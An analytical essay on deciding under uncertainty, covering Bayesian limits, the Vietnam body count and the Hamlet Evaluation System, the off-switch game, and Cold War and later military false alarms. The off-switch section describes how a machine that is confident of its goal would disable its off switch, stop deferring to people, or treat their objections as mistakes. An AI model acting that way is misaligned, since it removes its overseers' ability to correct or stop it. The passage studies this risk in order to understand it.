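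A Bayesian, who gives every uncertain proposition a probability and updates it by Bayes' rule, can reply that the bettor could toss a fair coin to choose between black and yellow. The chance of winning is then half the chance of black plus half the chance of yellow, which is exactly 1/3 whatever the mix of the two colours. Betting on red gives the same chance, so the unknown mix is no reason to pay extra for red. This reply works well for an urn, where the bettor can choose either colour for the same prize. But a government cannot toss a coin to decide whether to bet on invasion or on peace, because its losses in the two cases are very different.

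### Possibilities missing from the list

In Ellsberg's urn, everyone at least knows that the ball will be red, black or yellow. Leonard Savage, the statistician whose axioms Ellsberg was challenging, restricted his theory to situations where the possibilities are known in advance, which he called small worlds. Binmore (2017) reports in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage called its use elsewhere "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous". *Making decisions in large worlds* recounts the two proverbs Savage used to explain the restriction. One can always look before one leaps in a small world, but a large world has some bridges that one cannot cross before coming to them. *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* illustrates the difference with two design problems. A manufacturer can prove that a can design uses the least tin possible, but an aircraft maker designing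 a flight control system cannot foresee all the conditions in which it will fly.

An invented outbreak shows what can happen when someone uses the theory in a large world anyway. The doctors on a hospital ward know of two infections that could be making their patients ill, A and B, and think them equally likely. A blood marker appears in 60% of patients with A and 20% of patients with B. By Bayes' rule, each positive test multiplies the odds on A by 60/20, or 3, and each negative test multiplies them by 40/80, or 1/2. Unknown to anyone, the patients have a third infection, which produces the marker 45% of the time. After 100 tests, 45 of them positive, the odds on A are

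3⁴⁵ × (1/2)⁵⁵ ≈ 82,000 to 1.

After 200 tests in the same proportion, the odds are nearly 7 billion to 1. The doctors are now almost certain of something false, and every further batch of tests makes them more certain.

The arithmetic is correct. Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses on the list with one another, and infection A predicts 45 positive tests much better than B does, though still badly. If the patients really had A, fewer than 2 in 1,000 such outbreaks would produce 45 or fewer positives in 100 tests. A doctor who checked whether A fits at all would suspect that something was missing from the list. Statisticians routinely make such checks, but the rule of minimising expected loss gives no reason to make one, because at odds of 82,000 to 1 any further test looks like a waste of money. An opponent who knows what is on the list can also exploit what it leaves out.

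A decision-maker that maximises expected value accounts only for the errors it has listed, and it can be most confident where that list is wrong. The rule has this limit whoever applies it, so doctors who reason this way are no safer than a program that does.

### Three remedies and what they cost

Economists and statisticians have proposed several rules for decision-makers who distrust their own probabilities. At the start of the outbreak, before any tests, the ward must choose one treatment for everybody, and the losses are as follows.

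| Treatment | Loss if the infection is A | Loss if the infection is B |
|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 0 | 100 |
| Drug B | 150 | 0 |
| Supportive care | 55 | 55 |

If the doctors put the chance of infection A at 60%, the expected losses are 40 for drug A, 90 for drug B and 55 for supportive care, so they should give drug A. Suppose they can't defend 60% and will say only that the chance is between 30% and 90%.

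Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule for this situation in 1989, known as maxmin expected utility. The decider keeps a whole set P of probabilities, works out the lowest expected utility that each act could have under any of them, and picks the act for which this lowest value is highest. Written with losses, the rule is to choose the act a that minimises

max over p in P of E_p[loss(a)],

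where E_p is the average calculated with the probability p. Drug A has an expected loss of 100 × (1 − p), which is 70 at worst. Drug B has an expected loss of 150 × p, which is 135 at worst. Supportive care always has a loss of 55, so the rule selects it. The same rule accounts for the usual choices in Ellsberg's urn. At worst there are no black balls, so a bet on black may be worth nothing, while a bet on red is worth a third of the prize whatever the mixture. When P contains a single probability the rule is ordinary expected loss, and when it contains every possible probability the rule becomes Wald's minimax.

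The drawback is paralysis, because the more the doctors doubt, the less they will do. If they widen the range to run from 0% to 100%, the worst-case loss for drug A is 100, and they would prefer even useless supportive care that loses 99 in either case. Bayesians add that the doctors should average over their range. If A turns out to be the cause in six such outbreaks out of ten, doctors who average will lose an average of 40 per outbreak and the cautious ones 55. This argument is good when there will be many outbreaks. Knight thought that sensible people hardly ever treat a single case as completely isolated, but he made an exception for a decision that stakes one's whole fortune or life. Grave decisions are often of that kind, and the long-run average is little help in making them.

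Minimax regret, which agreed with minimax in the alarm example, can be less cautious. It picks the act a with the smallest worst-case value of

regret(a, s) = loss(a, s) − the smallest loss that any available act has in state s.

Suppose that drug B is out of stock. If the infection is B, the best available treatment is supportive care, so drug A has a regret of 45. If the infection is A, supportive care has a regret of 55. The doctors therefore choose drug A. Then a delivery of drug B arrives. The best treatment for infection B now has a loss of 0, so the largest regret for drug A rises to 100, while the largest regret for supportive care stays at 55. The largest regret for drug B is 150, so the doctors switch from drug A to supportive care and leave drug B unused.

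It is odd that a drug the doctors don't use should change their choice between the other two treatments. Bayesians point out that this can't happen with expected loss, because each treatment's expected loss depends only on its own row of the table. A defender of regret can answer that the delivery matters, because giving patients the wrong drug is a worse failure when the right one was available. But the doctors must then find every available option before they can rank any two, which is hard in an emergency.

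Neither rule would have saved the ward from its false certainty, because both use the same list of infections. The remaining remedy is to reserve some probability for "none of these". Call the reserve r, and divide the rest equally between A and B. The doctors must also say how likely the test results would be if the cause were something unlisted. Having no idea, they might treat every number of positives from 0 to 100 as equally likely, which gives each a probability of 1/101, or about 1%. Infection A gives exactly 45 positives a probability of only 0.083%. The odds on "none of these" against A are then

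r / ((1 − r)/2) × (1/101) / 0.00083.

If the doctors reserve a 1% probability for a cause missing from their list, that probability rises to 19% after 100 tests and to 94% after 200. The data that previously misled them now show that their list is wrong.

This remedy is itself Bayesian, and it requires somebody to invent the weights. If one in 10,000 is reserved for an unlisted cause, the probability of such a cause is only 0.2% after 100 tests, 14% after 200 and 93% after 300. As Bayesians point out, enough data will eventually outweigh the initial choice of any reserve above zero. That helps on a ward where new results arrive daily, but someone who must decide once, on the evidence at hand, will have no later results to correct the weight she started with.

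The losses are an even bigger difficulty. Nobody knows what drug A does to patients with an unknown infection, and no test on the ward can settle what loss to assign. Suppose the reserve is 1% and 100 tests have been done. If the loss for these patients is 200, drug A's expected loss is 39, which is still better than supportive care at 55. If the loss is 300, drug A's expected loss is 58, and supportive care is better.

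### Counting the dead and scoring the hamlets

All these rules take the losses as given. If the losses measure something other than what people want, better probabilities will only help them pursue the wrong goal more efficiently. The American war in Vietnam is a well-documented example.

Robert McNamara came to the Pentagon in 1961 from Ford, where he had been president and his statistical methods had helped rescue the failing company. *Are We Winning?* (Mushen and Schroden, 2014), a history of how the US military has measured its progress in war, describes what happened when he applied those methods to Vietnam. In 1966 the United States adopted a strategy of attrition, which aimed to reach a "crossover point" at which enemy soldiers were dying faster than their side could replace them. The number of enemy dead, or body count, was therefore the main measure of progress from 1966 to 1968.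 The purpose of the war was to preserve South Vietnam under its own government, and a rising body count was supposed to show progress toward that goal.

Field units supplied the counts, and their superiors wanted to see progress. Some units inflated their figures, and some included civilians. The Army War College's journal War Room reports that Douglas Kinnard, a retired general, later sent a 60-item survey to 173 Army generals who had commanded in Vietnam. Nearly two-thirds of the generals called the count "often inflated", according to History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*, and one wrote that many commanders had filed false reports to avoid losing their posts.

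Inaccuracy may not have been the main problem, though. Askonas (2017), in *A Vicious Entanglement, Part V*, argues that headquarters in Saigon followed more than 180 measures, and that its overall count of enemy dead was probably within 15% or 20% of the truth. The largest share of that count came from artillery and bombing, where assessors were more careful than infantry patrols. In his view, the Americans were wrong about the other side of the crossover calculation, because they greatly underestimated how many casualties North Vietnam would accept and how far it could control its losses by choosing when to fight. A perfect body count would not have corrected this error in the model.

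Askonas argues that the worst damage occurred in the field, where the body count became a target. He cites Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people are told to aim at it. Officers usually held a field command for six or twelve months, which was long enough to raise the body count but too short to build support for the government in a district. In Operation Speedy Express, the 9th Division reported 10,899 enemy dead but recovered only 748 weapons. The officials responsible for winning over the population were furious because the operation had undone years of their work, but the division's commander was promoted.

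The United States also tried to measure the political aim directly. In January 1967, at the defence secretary's request, American officials in Vietnam introduced the Hamlet Evaluation System. Every month, American advisers rated between 11,000 and 13,000 hamlets on military, political, economic and social conditions, and a computer in Saigon combined the ratings into a single figure for the country's pacification. Mushen and Schroden object that this process discarded what was particular to each place. For example, a hamlet that scores 5 for security and 1 for support of the government has the same average as one that scores 3 for both. But the first may be quiet only because the guerrillas already run it.

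In *Hamlet Evaluation System Study* (1968), Pool, Fowler and colleagues tested the system for the Army by visiting forty district teams and comparing the advisers' ratings with those of villagers, hamlet chiefs and outside analysts. They found no evidence that advisers were inflating their scores, and judged the system reasonably reliable for trends in security, though less clearly so for development. But they said they were testing reliability (whether different observers agree), not validity (whether the scores match the real state of pacification). No independent standard of pacification existed to compare the scores with. Observers can agree because they share a mistaken idea of what to look for, much as the separate component series gave the same wrong number of V-1 bombs.

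People ran this whole system, and many of them knew what was wrong with it. For its *Study on Military Professionalism*, the US Army War College (1970) questioned about 450 officers. They repeatedly described an ambitious commander, soon to move on, who was absorbed in producing statistics and too busy to listen to his subordinates. The study concluded that an individual officer could do little about this, because he needed results to compete for promotion. This is evidence against the fifth premise, that people do take their possible error into account. The officers had the understanding that Weizenbaum and Smith find lacking in machines, but the Army's rewards gave them good reason not to act on it.

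### The off-switch game

An officer who thinks the body count is the wrong goal can object, and a superior can relieve a commander who pursues it too far. A machine built to maximise a fixed score has a reason to prevent such interference, because it will score nothing more once someone switches it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) argues that uncertainty about the goal would give a machine a reason to leave its off switch working. The machine in the game tries to do what is good for a person without knowing exactly what that is, and it treats her decision to switch it off as evidence about what is good for her.

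The machine moves first. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the act and wait for her to either allow it or switch the machine off. Suppose the machine believes that the act is worth +10 to her with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and that she knows which. Switching off is worth 0.

| Machine's choice | Value if the act is good | Value if the act is harmful | Expected value |
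|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wait for someone who never errs | +10 | 0 | 8 |
| Wait for someone who errs 10% of the time | +9 | −2 | 6.8 |

If she never errs, waiting gains 4 more than acting at once, because she stops the act exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a machine never loses by waiting for someone who always chooses correctly, and that it gains whenever it thinks the act might be either good or bad.

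If she errs with probability e in either case, she lets a good act through with probability 1 − e and a harmful one with probability e. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e.

This is more than 4 only if e is below one third. If she is wrong more often than that, the machine's estimate is that she is better off if it acts without her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not offer the child an off switch.

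They also analyse a more realistic person, who makes most of her mistakes when little is at stake. If the machine's belief about the value of the act follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from waiting is

σ² × k − |μ| × c,

where k is how steeply her probability of approving rises with the value of the act, on average, and c is the probability that she overrules the machine's best guess. The second term is what the machine would expect to lose if lightning, and not a person, worked the switch. Waiting pays when the machine is unsure enough, and her choices follow the value of the act closely enough, to outweigh that loss.

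The same calculation applies when the decider is a person. A lieutenant who puts the same values on a strike should radio his captain if the captain is wrong less than a third of the time. The game therefore gives a clear case in which a program could account for its possible error about the goal by the same reasoning a conscientious subordinate might use.

### When the machine has no doubts left

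The machine has an incentive to wait only while it is unsure whether the act is good. If it becomes 98% sure, it will wait only for someone who errs less than about 4% of the time. If it is completely sure, it will not wait for anyone who errs at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove this, and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) also finds that a machine without uncertainty will disable its switch if the person is imperfectly rational.

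The game protects people from a machine that is rightly unsure of its goal, but does little when the machine is wrongly sure. Suppose the true chance of harm is 20%, the machine estimates it at 2%, and the person errs 10% of the time. The machine acts at once, which has a true expected value of 4, when waiting would have given 6.8. *The Veto Variable* (2026) treats well-founded uncertainty as a condition of the whole result, which weakens if the machine is overconfident or the person is irrational.

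Designers can't solve this by making the machine uncertain about everything. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a machine that is more uncertain than its evidence warrants produces less value, and that the loss is greater when it has more actions to choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) raises the same concern about a machine that asks too often to be useful. Asking also takes up the person's time, which the basic game leaves out. In the worked example, even a person who never errs is worth consulting only if the time lost is worth less than 4.

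A good machine also probably should not always obey. *The Veto Variable* describes work by Smitha Milli and colleagues showing that a machine that infers what people really want can serve them better than one that follows their literal instructions, because people sometimes give bad instructions. This is right if the machine's inferences are good, but a machine with a bad model of what people want would also conclude that it could serve them better by acting on its inferences.

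Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention another gap, which is that the machine in their game can learn about the goal only from the person at the switch. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself. They also compare their proof to the theorem that free information never makes a decision worse. Ahmed and Salow argue in *Don't Look Now* that this theorem may be false, and that gathering information before acting is rational only when it makes the act depend on the answer to a question.

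*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the person knows everything the machine knows. In its example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs the old or the new version of the operating system, and her assistant program knows which version the code it has obtained was written for. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these values:

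| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | +3 | −5 |
| New system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the user must decide without knowing which code it has. She expects an average of −1 on the old system and refuses, but expects +2 on the new one and agrees. The average over all four cases is 1. The pair do better if the assistant runs old code without asking, since that can do little harm, and asks only about new code, which she can then refuse on the old system and accept on the new one. This raises the average to 1.75. Even with a perfectly rational user and a shared goal, the best plan is for the assistant to act without asking her half the time.

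If the assistant could tell her which code it has, she could make every decision herself, and the average would rise to 2. But Garber and colleagues also show that giving the person more information, or letting the two exchange a limited amount, sometimes makes it optimal for the machine to defer less often. A person supervising a system that sees far more than she does therefore can't count on partial information to give her back control.

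Suppose that a machine learns a person's goal from what she approves and refuses, but considers only two candidate goals, both wrong. As evidence accumulates, it will become almost certain of whichever goal predicts her choices less badly, just as the doctors in the outbreak became certain of infection A. It will then treat her objections as mistakes and stop waiting for her. Reserving some probability for "none of these" would help, but that probability has to be large. With the values used above, a machine will wait for someone who is wrong one time in ten only if it thinks there is more than about a 5% chance that the act is harmful. To guarantee that it always waits, its designers would have to keep its estimate of that chance above 5% however much evidence it gathered, which Bayes' rule does not allow.

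## Military alarms and misidentifications, 1979 to 2003

A machine gains by waiting for a person's decision only if that person is right often enough. Some evidence comes from cases in which military officers had minutes to decide whether to believe what a computer showed them. In 1979, 1980 and 1983, officers doubted false warnings of nuclear attack. In 1988 the crew of an American cruiser mistook an airliner for a fighter and shot it down, and in 2003 American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. These cases test the fifth premise of the argument for human judgement, that people take into account that they might be wrong.

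### The NORAD alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command that watches for missile attacks, showed a mass launch of Soviet missiles. The same picture appeared at the Pentagon's command centre and at Strategic Air Command, which controlled the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. According to declassified records in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), NORAD was testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow passed into the live warning display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. Newspapers instead reported that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, and the Union of Concerned Scientists repeats this.

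The officers also had the satellites and radars that would detect a real launch, and these showed none. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, the officers took six minutes to establish this. Meanwhile ten fighters took off, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post left the ground without him.

The best-known part of the story is also the least certain. Robert Gates, a later defence secretary who heard the story from the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wrote that an aide, William Odom, telephoned Brzezinski to report 250 missiles and then 2,200. In Gates's account, Brzezinski was a minute from calling the president when Odom called back to say it was a false alarm. But a later posting by the National Security Archive puts the number on the screens at 1,400, and quotes Odom on an "eerie" warning call that he monitored in June 1980.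 Brzezinski may have combined his memories of two different nights.

The June alarms are better documented. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, by US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980), reports that the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles at 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, and more eighteen seconds later. Officers there telephoned NORAD, whose staff had no sign of any launch. The display cleared, then showed land-based missiles, and later the Pentagon's display showed submarine-launched missiles.

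The fault was in the communications equipment. NORAD kept its lines open by constantly sending messages in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A 46-cent chip was randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos, and NORAD could not see what it was sending. Its engineers set off the alarm again on 6 June when they ran the system in the same configuration to find the fault.

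The officers concluded within minutes that the data were false. The satellites and radars showed no missiles, the numbers did not change as they would in an attack, and different command posts were seeing different attacks. Besides consulting a second source, the officers asked whether the data looked like an attack at all, a check that the doctors in the outbreak example never made.

While the officers were checking the warning, Strategic Air Command ordered its bomber crews to start their engines. This would have saved some aircraft if the attack had been real, and the crews could switch the engines off if it was not. Such precautions still carry some risk, since the other side may see them and respond. The National Security Archive reports that journalists asked whether this could start a chain reaction, and that an American official would not promise that it couldn't. The procedure was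 also slow to stop, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the system as a whole had worked, because people caught the electronic error. But they also noted confusion at the command posts afterwards, and wondered whether the same officers would have recognised a real attack that began amid stray data. According to the National Security Archive, the political scientist Scott Sagan thought the outcome might have been worse during a political crisis or a Soviet missile test. Soviet forces had already launched four submarine missiles for training on 15 March 1980, and American officers had held a threat conference because the projected path of one was unusual.

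The institutions responsible for the system did less well than the officers on duty. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, blames poor management and unsuitable computers. The GAO also found that the Air Force had accepted the system in September 1979 without acting effectively on earlier recommendations. The first of these alarms came two months later. Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser, wrote afterwards that there was "a complacency about handling them that disturbs me". In 1985 the GAO reported that false events were still occurring.

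### Petrov's five missiles

Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning centre near Moscow on 26 September 1983. In the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalls a siren and a red screen displaying the word "launch". The computer rated the warning's reliability as "highest". The system then reported four more launches, and the message changed to "missile strike". Petrov had been instructed to go by the computer, but he telephoned headquarters and reported a malfunction. He knew he was right only after twenty-three minutes had passed without an explosion.

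His main reason, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, was that the United States would have opened a nuclear war with a barrage, not five missiles. He also distrusted the satellites, which were new, and the ground radar, which he trusted more, showed nothing. He told the BBC that the warning had also looked too good, because it had passed 28 or 29 separate checks and he was not sure a real launch could have done so.

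Some invented figures show how these clues change the odds of an attack. If a real first strike would begin with so few missiles one time in fifty, and a computer fault would show so few half the time, then seeing only five missiles divides the odds of an attack by 25. The newness of the satellites weakens the alarm, although it is not evidence about what the Americans were doing. If the system gives ten times as many false alarms as its designers believe, an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by only a tenth as much as they think.

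The Los Angeles Times' *Russian who 'saved the world' recalls his decision as 50/50* (2015) explains that the radar could detect missiles only well after their launch. In the first few minutes it would have shown nothing whether or not an attack was under way, so the lack of a radar detection was very weak evidence against an attack. Later in the missiles' flight, it would have been close to conclusive.

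Petrov said that after all this he thought the odds of an attack were 50-50. If seeing five missiles had divided the odds by 25, he must have been 96% sure of an attack before he took their number into account. If he was less sure than that, the number of missiles persuaded him less that night than it did in later accounts.

At even odds, the threshold rule makes the choice depend only on which mistake is worse. Reporting a real attack as a malfunction would have deprived the Soviet leadership of some minutes of warning, until the radar picked up the missiles. Reporting a malfunction as an attack could have helped to start a nuclear war. Given those losses, Petrov's choice was right, and would still have been right if an attack had been somewhat more likely than not. But Petrov denied that he had reasoned this way, telling his interviewer that he had no time to think about starting a world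 war and was only deciding how reliable the computer's information was. In Agrawal and colleagues' terms, he was making a prediction, and a prediction of 50% is not enough to decide what to do.

It is doubtful that Petrov prevented a war. The computer sent such alarms up the chain of command automatically, and at least three higher levels would have assessed this one. Soviet forces were also probably organised to survive an attack and then retaliate, rather than launch on a satellite warning alone. The BBC, however, calls Soviet retaliation almost certain, given the political climate of 1983, when Soviet leaders feared an American first strike. Either way, contradicting the computer took courage, since Petrov couldn't know what his superiors would do.

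Semi-official Russian accounts confirm that there was a serious false alarm in 1983, although one of them dates it to July. Petrov is the only source for what he noticed, how sure he was and what he said on the telephone, and he kept silent for ten years. Press reports that repeat his account add little evidence. For example, the Times of Israel, in *I realized that I had to make some kind of decision*, and the Los Angeles Times printed the same Associated Press interview. Memory can change the order of clues and how much each seemed to matter, but none of this is a reason to think he was lying.

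If his account is right, it gives only limited support to the fifth premise, because it implies that the safeguard depended on who happened to be on duty. He said that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that the others, who had learned to give and obey orders, would have passed the alarm on as real.

### Iran Air 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield for both airliners and military aircraft. It was Iran Air Flight 655, an Airbus leaving 27 minutes late on its regular route to Dubai. Seven minutes after takeoff, the Vincennes shot it down, killing everyone on board, roughly 290 people.

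The main evidence comes from the ship's data tapes. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the tapes with what the crew remembered. The ship's combat system, Aegis, had tracked the aircraft correctly. The aircraft was climbing steadily inside its air corridor, and its transponder was sending a civilian code.

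The first mistake came from a separate device that signals aircraft to transmit an identifying code. An operator pointed it at the Airbus as it took off and left it there for almost 90 seconds. The device did not follow the moving aircraft, so it was still receiving from the area around the airfield when it picked up a military code, probably from an aircraft on the ground. American intelligence associated that code with Iranian F-14 fighters. The operator announced an F-14, and somebody put that label on the large display in front of the captain, Will Rogers.

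Much of what the crew already knew made it plausible that the aircraft was an F-14. Iran had recently moved some of these fighters to Bandar Abbas, and intelligence had warned of an attack over the holiday weekend. The year before, Iraqi aircraft had mistakenly attacked an American frigate, the USS Stark. After this missed threat, American commanders received new instructions that they need not wait to be fired on before defending their ships, which made a false alarm more likely.

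One officer stood and called out that the aircraft might be a commercial airliner, and Rogers raised his hand to acknowledge it. Rogers had planned to fire at 20 nautical miles but held back because his crew detected no radar signals from a fighter. The crew sent repeated radio warnings, and nobody answered.

When the aircraft was about 15 miles away, a petty officer began to report, with growing urgency, that it was descending, although his own console showed it climbing. Rogers's chief adviser on air defence passed the report on as fact without checking his own console, which would also have shown the aircraft climbing. He said afterwards that he "had no reason to doubt them". Rogers decided to fire between 20 and 30 seconds after the first report of a descent. The missiles hit the Airbus at 13,500 feet.

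Fogarty called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person under stress unconsciously distorts new data to fit what he already expects. This is plausible, but Fogarty also thought it possible that the petty officer had confused range with altitude, or that others had heard his range figures as altitudes. Several crew members were sincerely certain that the aircraft had been descending before the missile hit it, but it had not. One could not get the figure of 7,800 feet out of his mind, though the aircraft passed through that altitude only as it fell, 33 seconds after it was hit.

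The officers who reviewed the investigation disagreed about whether this error mattered. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the final report of a descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought it unlikely to have been decisive, because Rogers was entitled to treat the aircraft as part of the Iranian attack until someone proved otherwise. Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if the combat system had been his only source of information.

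Crowe's argument assumes a particular base rate. In the month before, American ships in the Gulf had challenged 150 aircraft by radio, of which 125 were Iranian military and two were airliners. On those figures, an aircraft that the crew found suspicious enough to challenge was very unlikely to be an airliner. But more than a thousand commercial flights crossed the area every week, and ten were due to leave Bandar Abbas that day. How likely the threat looks depends on whether the aircraft is grouped with those the ships had challenged or with the flights that regularly crossed the area, and the crew had a few minutes to decide.

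Checking the altitude would have been much easier than choosing a base rate, since it needed only a glance at a console, and it could have saved 290 lives. If decision-makers are judged by whether they act better when error is more likely, Rogers did well to hold his fire at 20 miles, but his adviser failed by repeating the reports without checking them. Another American ship, the USS Sides, was tracking the same aircraft from about 18 miles away. Its captain judged the aircraft to be no threat, partly because it was emitting no radar signals and partly because of how earlier flights had behaved. However, his ship was not in the gun battle, and the aircraft was not flying straight towards it.

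### The Patriot batteries

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado in March and an American F/A-18 in April, killing three aircrew. Patriot is an air defence system whose computers classify objects detected by radar and show the results to the crew as symbols on a screen. It can run in semi-automatic or automatic mode, and the Washington think tank CNAS (2017) describes it as one of the first American systems able to use lethal force with little direct human oversight.

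The Fox News report *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* summarises the official review by the Defense Science Board (2005), an advisory panel to the Pentagon. The board found that the Patriot system had classified one friendly aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar and another as a ballistic missile. Patriot also sends aircraft a coded signal that friendly ones should answer, but this had worked very badly. The system operated largely automatically, and crews had learned to trust the software. Batteries also had poor links to other radars in the area, so a crew could be "very much alone" with what the computer showed.

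By 2003, many operators had become less able to question the computer. Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years and had lost some of the skills needed to track aircraft, according to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003). A person who formally makes the decision but has learned to accept what the software shows adds little protection against its errors. Researchers have studied the same problem in controlled experiments on automation bias.

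The board thought largely automatic operation would be right for a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq the batteries fired at only nine enemy missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties. With over 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, even very rare misclassifications will kill friendly crews. The board recommended giving operators more control. Under the automatic procedure, however, at least eight of the nine missile interceptions worked. More human control would probably save aircraft in a war like this one, but it could let missiles through in a heavier attack.

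People had also known for years that the identification signals performed poorly, a fault that had shown up in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it.

### Would a written rule have done as well?

American warning officers had an advantage over the crew of the Vincennes because their system was built to provide two kinds of evidence. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket motor, and radars later detect the missile itself. A natural rule is to treat an attack as real only when both detect it. Strategic Air Command adopted a similar rule after June 1980, when it told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's messages with data direct from the sensors before alerting the bombers. A program could apply such a rule. The table shows what it would have done in the four cases that Hart and Goldwater list as leading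 to American threat conferences in 1979 and the first half of 1980, and in the later cases.

| Case | What a second source would show | Result of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| October 1979: radar takes an old rocket body for a missile | No launch on the satellites | Reject the warning |
| November 1979: simulated attack on the screens | No launch on satellites or radars | Reject the warning |
| March 1980: Soviet training launch | Real missiles | Does not settle whether it is an attack |
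| June 1980: faulty chip | No launch on satellites or radars | Reject the warning |
| September 1983: Petrov | Nothing on radar, at first because it is too early | Wait, then reject the warning |
| July 1988: Vincennes | A climbing aircraft, but no reply by radio | Depends on the source chosen |
| 2003: Patriot | Often no reply from friendly aircraft | May confirm the mistake |

The rule would probably have done as well as Petrov did, and might have done better. It would have left the question open until radar could confirm or rule out an attack, while he reported a malfunction when he thought the odds were even. His report would have been wrong if the attack had been real, whereas following the rule would only have delayed the warning. Petrov had been given a bad instruction to go by the computer, and his case shows the value of someone who can disobey one, but he would not have needed to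 disobey a better instruction.

But waiting for the radar is also dangerous, because submarine missiles can arrive within minutes. Hart and Goldwater warn that these missiles could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts. If the radars were lost, a rule that always required radar confirmation would prevent any response to a real attack. An exception for lost radars would help, but the list of exceptions, like the heating controller's checks, may never be complete. The training launch of March 1980 also shows that two sensors can establish that missiles are in the air, but not why someone launched them.

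The rule also needs a second source whose silence is strong evidence. A working radar will almost always detect a real missile sooner or later, so if it still shows nothing after enough time, there is very probably no attack. The Airbus's silence was much weaker evidence that it was hostile. Fogarty thought that its pilot was probably too busy after take-off to listen to the emergency frequency, and that the American warnings did not make clear which aircraft they were meant for. An aircraft's failure to answer Patriot's coded signal is also weak evidence if the equipment often fails, because a friendly aircraft could then easily be silent too.

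For the Vincennes, a more useful rule would have required the air defence adviser to read the altitude himself before reporting it. Crowe recommended that officers confirm such reports, and Fogarty recommended that engineers consider adding altitude to the large display, which could not show it in 1988. Checking the altitude would have corrected the report, but if Crowe was right that the altitude mattered little, Rogers would have fired anyway.

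### The alarms nobody remembers

Nobody has ever launched a nuclear missile attack on the United States or the Soviet Union, so every warning of one was false and everyone who doubted a warning was right. A device that automatically rejected every warning would have the same perfect record as Petrov and the NORAD officers, and it would be useless in a real attack. These cases show that people can reject false alarms, but not how often the same people would have rejected true ones.

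These incidents are also a tiny part of what warning officers do. Hart and Goldwater report that from January 1979 to June 1980 the command posts held 3,703 routine conferences about harmless events and sensor changes, and another 147 to evaluate possible threats to North America, or about seven conferences a day in total. Only four cases led to a threat conference, and none reached the final stage, which would have brought in the president. This is an impressive record of sorting, but nobody has published how many officers were briefly fooled, or how many alarms a simple program would have sorted just as well.

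Even the official figures are incomplete. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no record of false data from its own computers and communications equipment, and its spokesmen could say only that it might happen two or three times a year. Another false alert, on 28 May 1980, became public only in 2012, when the National Security Archive published a memorandum that mentioned it.

Cases become famous partly because of how they end. An officer who doubts a false alarm may become a hero, but nobody hears about one who believes it and is corrected a minute later by a colleague. A misidentified airliner leads to an inquiry only if someone shoots it down. A collection of famous cases can therefore make people look wiser than they are at judging nuclear warnings, and make both people and machines look worse than they are at identifying aircraft.

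The choice of denominator matters just as much. The US Army Research Laboratory gives Patriot's friendly-fire rate in 2003 as 18% of engagements, which matches two friendly aircraft out of eleven targets. As a share of coalition flights, the rate was about one in 20,000. The first figure measures how reliable a decision to fire was, and the second measures the risk to a pilot on each flight. A comparison of machines and people that uses a different measure for each can be made to favour either one.

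A fair count would also need to decide whether people or machines were at fault in each case. The Vincennes tapes seem to show that the machine was right and the people were wrong, and Crowe stressed that Aegis had worked as designed. But the military code that started the mistake appeared on a machine that did not follow its target, and the large display had no room for the one number that might have exposed the error. In June 1980 the machine seems to have been wrong and the people right, but people had designed a test message that differed from an attack warning only in its zeros. A comparison of people and machines must give both the same cases and information, then score their decisions.

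Such a count also needs records that do not depend on memory. On the day of the shooting, the crew of the Vincennes reported that their target had been descending through 7,800 feet at 445 knots. The tapes show it climbing at about 380 knots. Without them, the crew's report might have remained the official version, supported by several honest witnesses. No comparable recording of Petrov's shift is public.

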